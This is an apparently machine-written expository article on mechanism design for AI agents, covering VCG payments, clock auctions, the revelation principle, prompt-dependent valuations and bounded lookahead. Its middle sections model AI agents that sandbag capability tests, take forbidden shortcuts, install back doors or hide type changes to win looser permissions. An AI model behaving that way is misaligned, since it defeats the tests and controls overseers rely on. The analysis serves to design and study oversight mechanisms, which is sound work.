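# Truthful mechanisms for many AI agents: bounded lookahead, coalitions and large numbers

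## Mechanisms, private information and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people, firms or programs that have their own interests and know things the rule-writer does not. Auctions, voting systems and schemes for assigning jobs to contractors are all mechanisms. A game theorist usually takes the rules as fixed and works out how the players will behave, while a mechanism designer starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. Leonid Hurwicz laid the formal groundwork between 1960 and 1973, during a long argument over central planning and markets. In *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms*, Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues (2010) trace the subject's arrival in artificial intelligence to the early 1990s, when researchers became interested in systems of many agents that each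 pursue their own utility.

An AI agent can take part in a mechanism much as a person can, for example by bidding for computing time or offering to do a job for a fee. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that such an agent will often act for someone else. The interests at stake are then those of the person or firm it represents.

A seller wants a ticket to go to the bidder who values it most, but knows only what the bidders claim. Three bidders value the ticket at $900, $1,000 and $400 (the figures come from Parkes and colleagues). Nisan shows in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the two obvious rules are open to manipulation. If the highest bidder gets the ticket for free, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, the $1,000 bidder should bid just over $900, provided it can guess what the others will bid.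 William Vickrey's 1961 solution was to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The $1,000 bidder then pays $900 whatever winning bid it makes. Bidding lower cannot reduce the price and might lose the ticket, while bidding higher changes the result only if someone else has bid more than $1,000, in which case the ticket would cost the bidder more than it is worth to them.

### The parts of a mechanism

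Take $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has a *type* $\theta_i$, which is whatever it knows privately and the designer would like to learn, such as its cost of doing a job. It sends a *report* $r_i$, which may or may not equal $\theta_i$. An *outcome rule* $f$ maps the full list of reports $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ to an outcome, for instance an assignment of jobs. A *payment rule* fixes the amount $p_i(r)$ that agent $i$ pays, and a negative amount means that the agent receives money. If outcome $a$ is worth $v_i(a, \theta_i)$ to an agent of type $\theta_i$, its *utility* is value minus payment:

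$$u_i(r; \theta_i) = v_i(f(r), \theta_i) - p_i(r).$$

Economists call such preferences quasilinear. This form assumes that agents are risk-neutral about money, and Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) warn in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* that truthfulness typically fails when they are not. The standard model also assumes that an agent has private information only about its own preferences. This excludes the example in the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* of a bidder who knows that the painting on sale is a forgery, since that information would change the other bidders' values too.

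### What it means for truth to be best

Write $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except agent $i$. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*, or *strategy-proof*, if for every agent, every true type $\theta_i$, every possible misreport $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$,

$$u_i(\theta_i, r_{-i}; \theta_i) \;\ge\; u_i(r_i, r_{-i}; \theta_i).$$

The agent does not need to predict how the others will behave, because its best report is the true one whether they are honest, dishonest or broken. The inequality is weak, meaning that a lie may do as well as the truth but never better.

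*Bayesian incentive compatibility* asks for less. Each agent has a probability distribution over the others' types and supposes that the others report truthfully, and honesty has to be best on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(r_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i)\big].$$

A designer might accept the weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, because it allows more mechanisms. In general, no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total value and keep the agents' payments summing to zero, a result that *Mechanism Design* credits to Green and Laffont. A Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism can do both. But an agent's reason to be honest then depends on its beliefs about the others being correct and on the others being honest too.

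A further relaxation allows a small gain from lying. In the *approximately incentive compatible* version that Balcan and colleagues use, the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(r_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i)\big] - \varepsilon.$$

Approximate strategy-proofness uses the same subtraction, but the bound must hold for every $r_{-i}$, not just on average. The size of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without a scale for utilities. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) restricts utilities so that no gain can exceed 1. This makes $\varepsilon$ a fraction of the largest possible gain rather than an amount in dollars, and every mechanism satisfies the bound when $\varepsilon = 1$.

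Approximate truthfulness matters in practice because most mechanisms in use can be manipulated. Balcan and colleagues give as examples first-price auctions for display advertising and the auctions that the US Treasury has used since 1929 to sell its bills. They also show how to estimate $\varepsilon$ from data by sampling the other agents' types, computing the average gain from each lie on a finite grid of true and reported types, and taking the largest average. Under mild conditions, the estimate approaches the true bound as the number of samples grows.

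### The revelation principle and its limits

A designer does not have to ask agents for their types, and could instead use several rounds of offers or questions unrelated to costs. Because of the *revelation principle*, theorists still mostly study mechanisms in which agents report their types. Under this principle, if a mechanism produces a given outcome when every agent plays a dominant strategy, then a strategy-proof mechanism in which each agent reports its type produces the same outcome with the same payments. A similar result holds for Bayesian equilibrium.

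The proof adds a layer of software between the agents and the original mechanism. Each agent reports its type to the layer, which then plays the original game for that agent as an agent of that type would. If an agent lies, the layer plays the strategy of a different type. That can't do better for the agent than the strategy it would have chosen itself, so it has no reason to lie.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, stresses that the principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one, so the new mechanism may have other equilibria in which agents lie. *Mechanism Design* notes that the principle also assumes agents have unlimited reasoning ability. Balcan and colleagues point to settings where this assumption matters because a manipulable mechanism can serve the designer better than any truthful one if the agents cannot solve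 hard computational problems, and equally well if they can. Multi-round mechanisms also remain useful because, as Nisan observes, they can greatly reduce how much the agents have to compute and communicate.

Asking agents to report their types helps only if some truthful rule is worth using, and without payments there usually isn't one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more outcomes can win and agents may rank the outcomes in any order, a deterministic rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, which always chooses one fixed agent's favourite. To do better, a designer has to restrict the preferences that agents can have or introduce payments.

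Restricting preferences works, for example, when each agent has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it. Parkes and colleagues use the example of placing a building along a campus mall for three people who want it at 100, 200 and 400 metres. The median rule puts it at 200, and the person who wants it at 100 can move it only by reporting a number above 200, which moves it further away. The mean rule would put it at about 233, and the same person could move it to 200 by reporting 0.

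### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

Payments open a much wider door. The *VCG mechanism*, which Vickrey, Clarke and Groves developed in work published between 1961 and 1973, extends the second-price auction to almost any decision. Let $\hat v_j(a)$ be the value that agent $j$'s report assigns to outcome $a$. The mechanism chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest reported total,

$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \sum_j \hat v_j(a),$$

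and charges agent $i$ the *Clarke payment*,

$$p_i = \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the best total the others could have had without agent $i$, and the second is the total they get at the chosen outcome. The difference is the loss that agent $i$'s presence causes them.

To see why truth is dominant, substitute the payment into agent $i$'s utility:

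$$u_i = \Big[v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(a^*)\Big] - \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(b).$$

The last term does not depend on agent $i$'s report, so the report can affect only the bracket, which is the sum of agent $i$'s true value and the other agents' reported values. The report can change the bracket only by changing $a^*$. If agent $i$ reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses $a^*$ to maximize this sum, so a lie can at best achieve the same total. This holds whether or not the other agents report truthfully.

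Truthful reporting would remain a dominant strategy if the last term were any other quantity that does not depend on agent $i$'s report. The mechanisms of this form are called Groves mechanisms. *Mechanism Design* cites a result by Green and Laffont that, when agents may have any valuation, these are the only strategy-proof mechanisms that pick the outcome with the highest total value.

### Four agents and two tasks

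A client needs two identical tasks done, and each agent can do one. Agents A, B, C and D have private costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9. An outcome is a pair of agents who do the work. An agent's value is minus its cost if it works and zero otherwise. If all four agents report their costs honestly, the pair with the highest total value is A and B, at $-5$.

The Clarke payment needs care when agents have costs. If the maximum in its first term ran over all six pairs, including those in which agent $i$ works, A would do a task costing 2 and receive nothing, and C would owe 3 despite doing no task. Truthful reporting would still be dominant, but agents would do better not to participate. Nisan therefore takes the first term to be the best total the others could achieve without agent $i$. Without A, the tasks go to B and C, for a total of $-8$. At the chosen outcome, the agents other than A have a total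 of $-3$. A's payment is therefore $-8 - (-3) = -5$, so the client pays A 5.

| Agent | Cost | Others' best total without it | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Clarke payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −8 | −3 | −5 (receives 5) | 3 |
| B | 3 | −7 | −2 | −5 (receives 5) | 2 |
| C | 5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent faces a threshold equal to the second-lowest report among the other three. If it reports less than the threshold, it gets a task and receives the threshold as its fee. A's threshold is 5. Any report below 5 earns A the same fee of 5 and the same gain of 3, and any report above 5 loses it the task. B's threshold is also 5, so B can do no better than its gain of 2. C's threshold is 3. To win a task, C would have to report less than 3, and it would then receive 3 for work that costs it 5. D faces the same threshold and would lose 6.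 No agent gains by lying, and this holds whatever the others report, because an agent's own report does not affect its threshold.

The client pays 10 for work that costs the agents 5, and it pays the extra 5 because it doesn't know their costs. If it tried to save money by paying A and B only what they ask for, an honest A would make no profit, while an A that asked for slightly less than 5 would make almost 3. Any $\varepsilon$ that bounds the gain from lying under this rule must be at least 3.

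### The same sale as a falling-price clock

The client can reach the same result without asking the agents to report their costs. It announces a price per task, say 10, and lowers it steadily. An agent may leave at any time but cannot return, and each agent leaves when the price reaches its cost. D leaves at 9 and C at 5. Two agents remain, so the client stops lowering the price and pays A and B 5 each.

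This is a simple case of a descending clock auction. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (Balkanski, Garimidi and colleagues, 2021) defines this format as one in which prices never rise and depend only on public information, sellers who leave cannot return, and winners receive the last price they accepted. In the paper's auctions, the buyer has a fixed budget, and the auction continues until the total offered to the remaining sellers fits within it. With a single common price and a budget of 10, this stopping rule would also end this sale at a price of 5.

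An agent needs little calculation to decide whether to stay in a descending auction. Suppose the price is 6 and A's cost is 2. Leaving now gives A 0. Staying cannot give it less and may give it more, because A can still leave when the price reaches 2. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (2024) observes that if the sellers did report their costs, a descending auction would use each report only to check whether the price had fallen below it.

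In the sealed version, A has to understand the threshold argument and trust the client to compute A's fee from the other reports as promised. Balkanski and colleagues note that bidders often lie in sealed auctions that are provably strategy-proof, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of verifying that property. The revelation principle does not distinguish between the two forms, since both assign the same tasks to the same workers for the same fees.

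### What the guarantee takes for granted

The example assumes that A has a settled type, so its cost is 2 before the client asks and stays 2 however the client phrases the question. That is far from certain for a language model whose stated valuation may shift with its prompt. Even a conventional agent may have to work to find out its own costs. Balcan and colleagues point out that Vickrey's auction stops being incentive compatible when it takes substantial resources for bidders to determine their own values.

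It also assumes that A can see that truth is best. An agent that cannot follow the dominance proof may not report truthfully, even though doing so is in its interest. The clock makes this easier to see, and *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) gives a formal test for when a cognitively limited agent can recognise that a strategy is dominant.

Finally, these results assume that each agent acts alone. Every inequality above changes one report and holds the rest fixed, and the constant term in the VCG payment is constant only for an agent that cannot influence the others' reports. In the task sale, C's report sets the fee for both A and B, so the three have an opportunity to gain by coordinating their reports that none of them has alone.

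## What AI agents hold private, and whether they have a true report to make

In Vickrey's auction, each bidder has one private number, the item's value to them. Once the auctioneer learns these numbers, the item goes to whoever values it most, and nothing the bidders do afterwards can spoil the result. When an AI agent takes on a job, the client may not know the agent's cost, what it is trying to achieve, which tasks it can carry out or what it will discover while working. The agent also has to do the work after making its report, so its later actions can still spoil the result.

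Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by three economists, put all of this into the agent's type:

$$t = (A[t],\, u[t],\, h[t],\, \pi[t]).$$

Here $A[t]$ is the set of actions the agent can take, and $u[t]$ is its payoff from each action in each state of the world $\theta$. Its belief about the state is $h[t]$, and $\pi[t]$ describes how informative a private signal it will receive before it acts. The payoff is the agent's *alignment*, and the actions and signal make up its *capability*. The human has a separate payoff $v(a, \theta)$, and the designer does not know how much the agent's payoff differs from it.

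Bergemann and colleagues allow the preferences in an AI agent's payoff function to be read literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or more loosely, as shorthand for a consistent pattern of choices. Economists have long used the looser reading for people, since an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain produces a bid.

### Hiding a capability and faking one

In the standard model any type can report any other type. That is wrong for capabilities. A model that can write a working exploit can fail a test of exploit-writing on purpose, but a model that cannot write one has no way to pass. Bergemann and colleagues write $t \trianglerighteq \hat t$ when type $t$ can pass every test that type $\hat t$ can pass, and they let type $t$ claim only the types in

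$$C(t) = \{\hat t : t \trianglerighteq \hat t\}.$$

A "report" here can be a test score, an interview, a track record or any other behaviour the designer uses to decide how to treat the agent later. Deliberately underperforming on such a test is called *sandbagging*. The paper cites experiments in which models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

A test prevents weak models from imitating strong ones only if it measures capability reliably. If the answers have leaked, a weak model can pass, and imitation is no longer one-sided. The asymmetry also doesn't extend to alignment, because a misaligned agent can claim to be an aligned agent of equal or lower capability.

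### Honesty and obedience together

The agent reports a type $\hat t$. The mechanism replies with a recommended plan, which names an action for each signal the agent might see, and with a schedule of rewards $r(\hat t, a, \theta)$. A reward of $-\infty$ stands for a prohibition. The agent then sees its signal $s$ and picks any action it is capable of. Incentive compatibility requires that for every true type $t$, every claim $\hat t \in C(t)$ and every rule $d$ for choosing an action from the plan and the signal,

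$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[u[t](a(s),\theta) + r(t, a(s), \theta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[u[t](d(\hat a, s),\theta) + r(\hat t, d(\hat a, s), \theta)\big],$$

where $a$ is the plan for an honest report and $\hat a$ the plan for the false one. The agent must want to report honestly and then to obey, and the inequality also has to rule out lying and disobeying together.

Checking separately that an agent gains nothing by lying and nothing by disobeying is not enough, because it may still gain by doing both. Suppose a strong software agent can patch a program, rewrite it or install a back door, and that these are worth 0, 1 and 3 to it. A weak agent can only patch. If an agent reports that it is strong, the designer recommends a rewrite, pays a bonus of 1 for it and sets a fine of 5 for a back door. If an agent reports that it is weak, the designer pays a bonus of 1 for a patch and sets no fine,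 since a weak agent could not install a back door. An honest strong agent gets 2 by rewriting and −2 by installing the back door, so it obeys. If it pretends to be weak, it gets 1 by patching but 3 by installing the back door. The designer can prevent this without giving anything up by forbidding everything except a patch after a report of weakness.

A revelation principle still holds in this setting, and its proof again puts a layer of software between the agent and the original mechanism. Here, though, the layer might send a message that the agent's true type could not have sent. Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by requiring that whenever $t \trianglerighteq \hat t$, type $t$ can send every message that $\hat t$ can. Every lie to the layer then corresponds to a deviation that the agent could have made in the original mechanism but rejected.

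### Which behaviour rewards can induce

If the designer cannot observe the state, rewards can depend only on the report and the action. Bergemann and colleagues show exactly which policies such rewards can support, using two nested conditions.

The inner condition concerns obedience. Let $U_t(a, s)$ be what type $t$ expects from action $a$ after signal $s$, before any reward, and let $a_k$ be the action that the policy assigns after signal $s_k$. For every cycle of signals $s_1, \dots, s_K$, with $s_{K+1} = s_1$, the policy must satisfy

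$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[U_t(a_k, s_k) - U_t(a_{k+1}, s_k)\big] \ge 0.$$

In words, the agent cannot raise its total payoff by shifting the assigned actions one place around the cycle. Rewards cancel because the same actions appear on both sides. For example, suppose an agent should spend heavily in a strong market and lightly in a weak one. If heavy spending is worth 6 to it in a strong market and 5 in a weak one, and light spending is worth nothing, a charge between 5 and 6 for heavy spending produces this behaviour. If the agent instead prefers heavy spending in a weak market and light spending in a strong one, no reward based on spending alone will work.

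The outer condition concerns honesty. Let $G_t(\hat t)$ be the value to type $t$ of the reward schedule meant for $\hat t$, when $t$ takes whatever action suits it best under that schedule. For every cycle of types in which each can claim to be the next,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[G_{t_k}(t_k) - G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})\big] \ge 0.$$

With finitely many types, rewards can induce a policy exactly when the agent can take the assigned actions, the inner condition holds for every type, and the designer can choose reward schedules that also satisfy the outer condition. A linear program can check a given policy in polynomial time, but finding the best policy is harder.

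The outer condition is much weaker when imitation is one-sided. If the types differ in capability so that no two of them can each imitate the other, there are no cycles to check. The designer can then always induce honest reports of capability by paying a premium for demonstrated strength, which weak agents cannot claim, as long as the designer can make the premium large enough and the agent responds to it.

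### Sandbagging with permissions

Developers usually respond to a capability test by granting or withholding permissions, which leaves no room for such a premium. The paper's sandbagging example shows what difference this makes. Suppose the agent makes trades, and the right size for a trade is a number $\theta$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The human's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$. The agent would like to trade $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias, and $c$ is the largest trade it can carry out. The human cannot see $\theta$ and sets only a cap $\bar a$ that depends on the capability the agent has shown. The agent then trades

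$$a = \min\{\theta + b,\; c,\; \bar a\}.$$

Raising the cap matters only when it binds, which is when $\theta > \bar a - b$. For a cap above $b$, the marginal benefit to the human is

$$\int_{\bar a - b}^{1} 2(\theta - \bar a)\, d\theta = (1-\bar a)^2 - b^2,$$

and this reaches zero at $\bar a = 1 - b$. A human who knew the agent's capability and bias would therefore set the cap at $\min\{c, 1-b\}$. More biased agents get tighter caps.

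The human does not know $c$, but in this example does know how bias varies with it. An agent can claim any capability below its own, so it will be honest only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. Otherwise, some agents could get a looser cap by understating their capability.

Bergemann and colleagues plot a case in which bias falls with capability, $b = 0.5 - 0.4c$. As $c$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the ideal cap rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A strong agent therefore gains nothing by sandbagging, and the human does as well as if the agent's capability were public.

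Now let bias rise with capability, as in their profile $b = 0.4c - 0.1$. The ideal cap rises to about 0.786 at $c = 0.786$ and then falls to 0.7 at $c = 1$. The strongest agent has a bias of 0.3. If it is honest it gets a cap of 0.7 and an expected loss, by its own standards, of 0.072. If it scores 0.786 on purpose, it gets the looser cap and a loss of about 0.045. The ideal schedule therefore fails, and the best the human can do is to set one cap for everyone, at

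$$a^* = 1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b(c)^2 \mid c > a^*]}.$$

If all capabilities in this range are equally likely, $a^*$ is about 0.75. Testing the agent doesn't raise the human's payoff above what the single cap gives. When bias first rises and then falls, the best schedule sets one cap for agents of intermediate capability and gives more discretion to those that show they are very capable.

The example assumes that bias is a known function of capability. A developer who does not know whether stronger models are better or worse aligned cannot tell which of these cases applies, and the value of its tests depends on which one does.

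### Types that change while the agent works

In that model the agent reports once and acts once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to a relationship over many dates. The type at date $t$, written $\tau_t$, has the same four parts as before, but any of them can change between dates, partly as a result of what the agent does. Tian also separates the set $A_t$ of actions the agent can carry out from the set $D_t$ that the mechanism authorises, and the agent picks its action from their overlap, $A_t \cap D_t$. The designer may see only an outcome whose probability depends on the action, rather than the action itself, so rewards have to depend on outcomes.

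The designer can then use future permissions to control present behaviour. Suppose a forbidden shortcut is worth 2 to an agent today and sets off an alarm half the time. If the alarm goes off, the agent loses its access next month, which is worth 6 to it then, and it discounts next month by a factor of 0.9. The expected penalty is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 2.7$, which is more than 2, so the agent obeys. If its type changes and access is now worth only 4, the penalty falls to 1.8, which is too small to deter it. The designer would need the agent to report this change honestly, which the agent may prefer not to do.

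Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting and reduces the incentive problem to a check at each date. Let $z_t$ summarise the public history. Let $V_t(\tau_t, z_t)$ be what the agent expects from being honest and obedient from now on, and let $\hat V_t(\tau_t, z_t; \hat\tau_t)$ be what it expects from claiming $\hat\tau_t$ today, taking its best available action, and then returning to honesty and obedience. Honesty requires

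$$V_t(\tau_t, z_t) \;\ge\; \hat V_t(\tau_t, z_t; \hat\tau_t) \quad \text{for every } \hat\tau_t \in C_t(\tau_t),$$

with equality when the report is true. After each truthful report, the recommended action must also be best for every signal the agent might see.

The check also covers longer plots, such as an agent sandbagging for a year to earn trust and then abusing it. If the conditions hold in every situation the agent could reach, including those it reaches by lying, the agent cannot gain from any sequence of lies and disobedient acts. The proof works backwards from the last date or, if there is no last date, requires that payoffs in the distant future hardly matter. It also needs $\tau_t$ to contain everything from the agent's private past that still affects its choices. An agent with a long memory could therefore have a very large type to report.

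The designer must also leave an agent some profit because of what it knew at the start. Tian calculates this *information rent* for a type that is a single number. The rent at a later date depends on how much the initial type still affects the current one. If half of any difference in type carries over from each date to the next, only an eighth of the initial difference is left by the fourth date. This gives the designer a reason to restrict an agent more at the beginning than later on. One-sided verification can add a second rent. Hidden action instead limits what the designer can get the agent to do at all, and that limit need not ease with time.

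### What agents know about each other

With several agents, a type also includes the agent's beliefs about the other agents' types, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. A designer can put those beliefs to use. Suppose each type of agent $i$ assigns different probabilities $\beta_i[t_i]$ to the others' types. Bergemann and colleagues score a report $\hat t_i$ against the others' reports $\hat t_{-i}$ with

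$$\Lambda\Big(2\beta_i[\hat t_i](\hat t_{-i}) - \big\|\beta_i[\hat t_i]\big\|^2\Big).$$

If the others are honest, an agent of type $t_i$ that reports $\hat t_i$ lowers its expected score by $\Lambda\,\|\beta_i[t_i] - \beta_i[\hat t_i]\|^2$. The rest of the reward cancels the payoff that the reported type would get from the desired action, and rules out all other actions. Let $M$ be the most an agent could gain from a lie before counting the change in its score, and let $\delta$ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two different types. Honesty is then best for any $\Lambda \ge M/\delta$.

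In the paper's small example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one agent, chosen at random, has type L and the other has type H. An agent of type H therefore thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an agent of type L is certain of it. With $\Lambda = 1$, an agent of type H expects a score of 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. An agent of type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying, so both types expect to score 2/9 more by telling the truth.

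The theorem's strong result depends on strong assumptions. The designer knows which beliefs go with which type and can raise rewards freely and without limit, the agents do not coordinate their reports, and the list of types is finite. Tian points out that when types vary continuously, a lie of size $x$ may bring a gain proportional to $x$, while a smooth quadratic score imposes a loss proportional to $x^2$. If the gain is $x$ and the loss is $100x^2$, every lie smaller than 0.01 still benefits the agent. A larger multiplier narrows this range but does not eliminate it.

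Tian's revelation principle and date-by-date check extend to many agents under further conditions. In particular, the mechanism must be able to communicate with each agent privately, so that replacing the original rules with direct reports does not reveal to one agent what another has reported. The check then runs agent by agent, and each comparison changes one agent's behaviour while the rest keep to their equilibrium strategies. The agents' incentives still depend on one another's actions, because one agent's hidden action can change the outcomes that determine another agent's reward, or the permissions that other agent has left at the next date.

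### Does a prompt-dependent agent break VCG?

Everything so far supposes that the agent has a type to report. A language model may not have one, since it may rank two outcomes one way under one prompt and the opposite way under another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that the VCG mechanism therefore no longer guarantees truthful reporting. Its theorem is that for any payment scheme there are prompts under which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

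The proof uses two prompts, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and two outcomes, $a$ and $a'$. Agent 1 prefers $a$ under $\pi$ and $a'$ under $\pi'$, and its actual prompt is $\pi$. Let $S(x)$ be the total value of outcome $x$ to the other agents.

1. The other agents' values are such that the mechanism chooses $a$ if agent 1 reports its valuation under $\pi$, and $a'$ if it reports its valuation under $\pi'$.
2. Agent 1 pays $p_1 = S(\text{chosen outcome}) - S(\text{outcome without agent 1})$, and its utility is its value minus this payment.
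3. Let $D = v_1^{\pi}(a) - v_1^{\pi}(a')$, which is positive, and let $\alpha = S(a) - S(a')$. Misreporting costs agent 1 $D$ in value and lowers its payment by $\alpha$.
4. The lie therefore pays if $\alpha > D$, and since the others' values are free, the proof picks them to make this true.

The mistake is in step 2, where the thesis reverses the two terms of the Clarke payment. Its rule pays an agent for harming the others. With the correct sign, misreporting raises agent 1's payment by $\alpha$, so the lie pays only if $D + \alpha < 0$, which means

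$$v_1^{\pi}(a) + S(a) \;<\; v_1^{\pi}(a') + S(a').$$

But the mechanism chose $a$ on the truthful report because $a$ had the highest total. The inequality contradicts step 1, so no profitable lie exists.

For example, suppose two firms share a server that can run either a security scan or a software build tonight. Firm 1's agent values the scan at 10 and the build at 6 if it is prompted to be thorough, but the scan at 3 and the build at 12 if it is prompted to be quick. Its actual prompt is to be thorough. Firm 2's agent values the scan at 8 and the build at 2.

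| First agent's report | Outcome | Payment in the thesis | Utility | Clarke payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough (true) | Scan | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Quick (false) | Build | −6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Under the thesis's rule, the first agent receives 6 for making firm 2's agent worse off by 6, and it gains 2 by lying. Under the Clarke payment, it pays 6 instead, and it loses 10 by lying.

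The proof also has two smaller problems. The others' values in step 4 cannot be arbitrary, because the mechanism must still choose $a'$ after the lie, which requires $\alpha$ to be no larger than agent 1's preference for $a'$ under $\pi'$. In the example, $\alpha$ must lie between 4 and 9, and if the preference were weaker under the second prompt than under the first, no value of $\alpha$ would work. The proof also concludes that truthful reporting is "strictly dominated", which would require the lie to do better whatever the others report, but it considers only one set of reports. If firm 2's agent valued the scan at 20 and the build at nothing, the server would run the scan after either report and the lie would gain nothing, even with the payment reversed.

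The argument does not depend on the prompts. The valuation under $\pi'$ appears only as a false report, and VCG's guarantee already covers every false report, whatever its source. As long as an agent knows its valuation when it reports and keeps it until the outcome, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under every prompt. Guo lists the agent's knowledge of its own valuation as an assumption of the theorem, but VCG already depends on it. The thesis recommends mechanisms that require little lookahead instead of VCG, and those need a different justification.

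### Whose valuation, and at what time

Prompt-dependence does cause a problem for VCG, though a different one from the problem in the theorem. With the same server and Clarke payment, suppose firm 1 values the scan at 10 and the build at 6. An employee has told the firm's agent to be quick, so the agent values the scan at 3 and the build at 12. It reports these values honestly, the server runs the build, and the agent pays 6. By its own valuation, the agent gains $12 - 6 = 6$, whereas reporting the firm's values would have brought it the scan, worth only 3 to it. Honesty is its best strategy, as the VCG proof shows. But the firm pays 6 for a build worth 6 to it and gains nothing, when a report of its own values would have gained it 10. The two firms together get a value of 8 instead of 18.

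The auction has worked correctly, but on the wrong valuation. No change to the payments will fix this, because the mechanism receives only the report, which doesn't show whether the values are the firm's or were induced by the prompt. The same problem arises in Guo's running example, where a compliance assistant serves a bank-like institution, its regulators and its auditors. The institution can choose a lenient prompt for one audience and a strict prompt for another. Whoever writes the prompt is the strategic party, and the designer has to decide whether that party's valuation is the one that counts.

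The other difficulty is that an agent's valuation can change after it reports. Suppose the agent is thorough when it reports, so the server is due to run the scan and the agent owes nothing. Before the scan starts, someone changes the prompt to the quick one, and the scan is now worth 3 to the agent. If it had reported the later valuation, it would have got the build for a payment of 6 and ended with $12 - 6 = 6$. Its report was true when made, but leaves it 3 worse off.

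If the agent can foresee the change, the VCG argument still works, but a true report now means the agent's expected values. Suppose the prompt will change with probability $q$ whatever the agent reports. The agent's expected value is then $10 - 7q$ for the scan and $6 + 6q$ for the build, and reporting these values is a dominant strategy if the agent maximises its expected utility. With firm 2's agent reporting as before, the server runs the build only if $q$ is above $10/13$, or about 0.77. If the agent cannot foresee the change, the designer can ask again closer to the time. The agent's type then evolves between reports, and Tian's conditions apply if the change follows a known probability law.

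Both cases still assume that a model has a single valuation under any one prompt. Bergemann and colleagues cite encouraging but partial evidence for this. GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when they allocated resources, and larger models made more transitive choices between pairs of outcomes. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their own results as conditional on the prompt, because measured preferences can depend on it.

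The proof of the revelation principle assumes that an agent's type stays the same when a direct question replaces the original mechanism. For a language model, that question changes the prompt, which may change the type. A model that would stay in a clock auction until the price fell to 2 might report a different cost when asked for one on a form. The direct mechanism would then be truthful about a different cost from the one the model would have acted on in the auction.

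## Bounded lookahead, and mechanisms that depend on it

Agent A never had to plan the whole auction in the falling-price sale of two tasks, because it could always stay in and leave later. How far ahead an agent plans affects which mechanisms it will play truthfully. Some mechanisms require a little foresight, and others work only because agents have so little.

### What bounded lookahead means

An agent with *lookahead $k$* chooses its current move together with a plan for at most $k$ further moves of its own, and leaves every move after those open. If $a_t$ is its move at its $t$-th turn, then at turn $t$ it settles on

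$$(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k}),$$

where each later entry may depend on what the agent sees before it gets there. With $k = 0$ it plans nothing beyond the current move. The count covers only the agent's own moves, so if a hundred rivals act between two of its turns, that is still one step.

At its next turn the agent can make a new plan, which need not agree with the old one. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a bidder who values an object at $40 in an auction where the price rises by $1 at a time. At $1, the bidder reasons that quitting gives $0, while bidding now and quitting at $2 gives at least $0 and perhaps $39. At $2 it reasons the same way and plans to quit at $3. It keeps abandoning these plans, but it bids exactly as it would have if it had planned the whole auction.

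The definition doesn't specify how the agent values what happens after its plan ends. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, assume that the agent expects the worst possible outcome, including the worst choices it could make itself. Another convention is that the agent ignores payoffs beyond its horizon. The two assumptions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a free trial leads to a charge of 50 unless the agent later cancels it. An agent with $k = 0$ that expects the worst refuses the trial, while one that ignores later payoffs accepts it.

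### Four limits that resemble it

A failure to reason about other agents' possible moves can look like short lookahead. In a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin that Li reports, people bid in either rising-price auctions or sealed second-price auctions. The price ended at the second-highest value, as truthful bidding predicts, in 76% of the rising-price auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed ones, even though each person played 30 times. Short lookahead cannot explain this, because each bidder in a sealed auction moves only once. The difficulty is in comparing one's possible bids against every bid the others might make. In chess, a player can fail because of short lookahead alone. When White can force a win, the winning strategy works whatever Black does, so White has no cases to compare, but players still miss it because they would have to plan many moves ahead.

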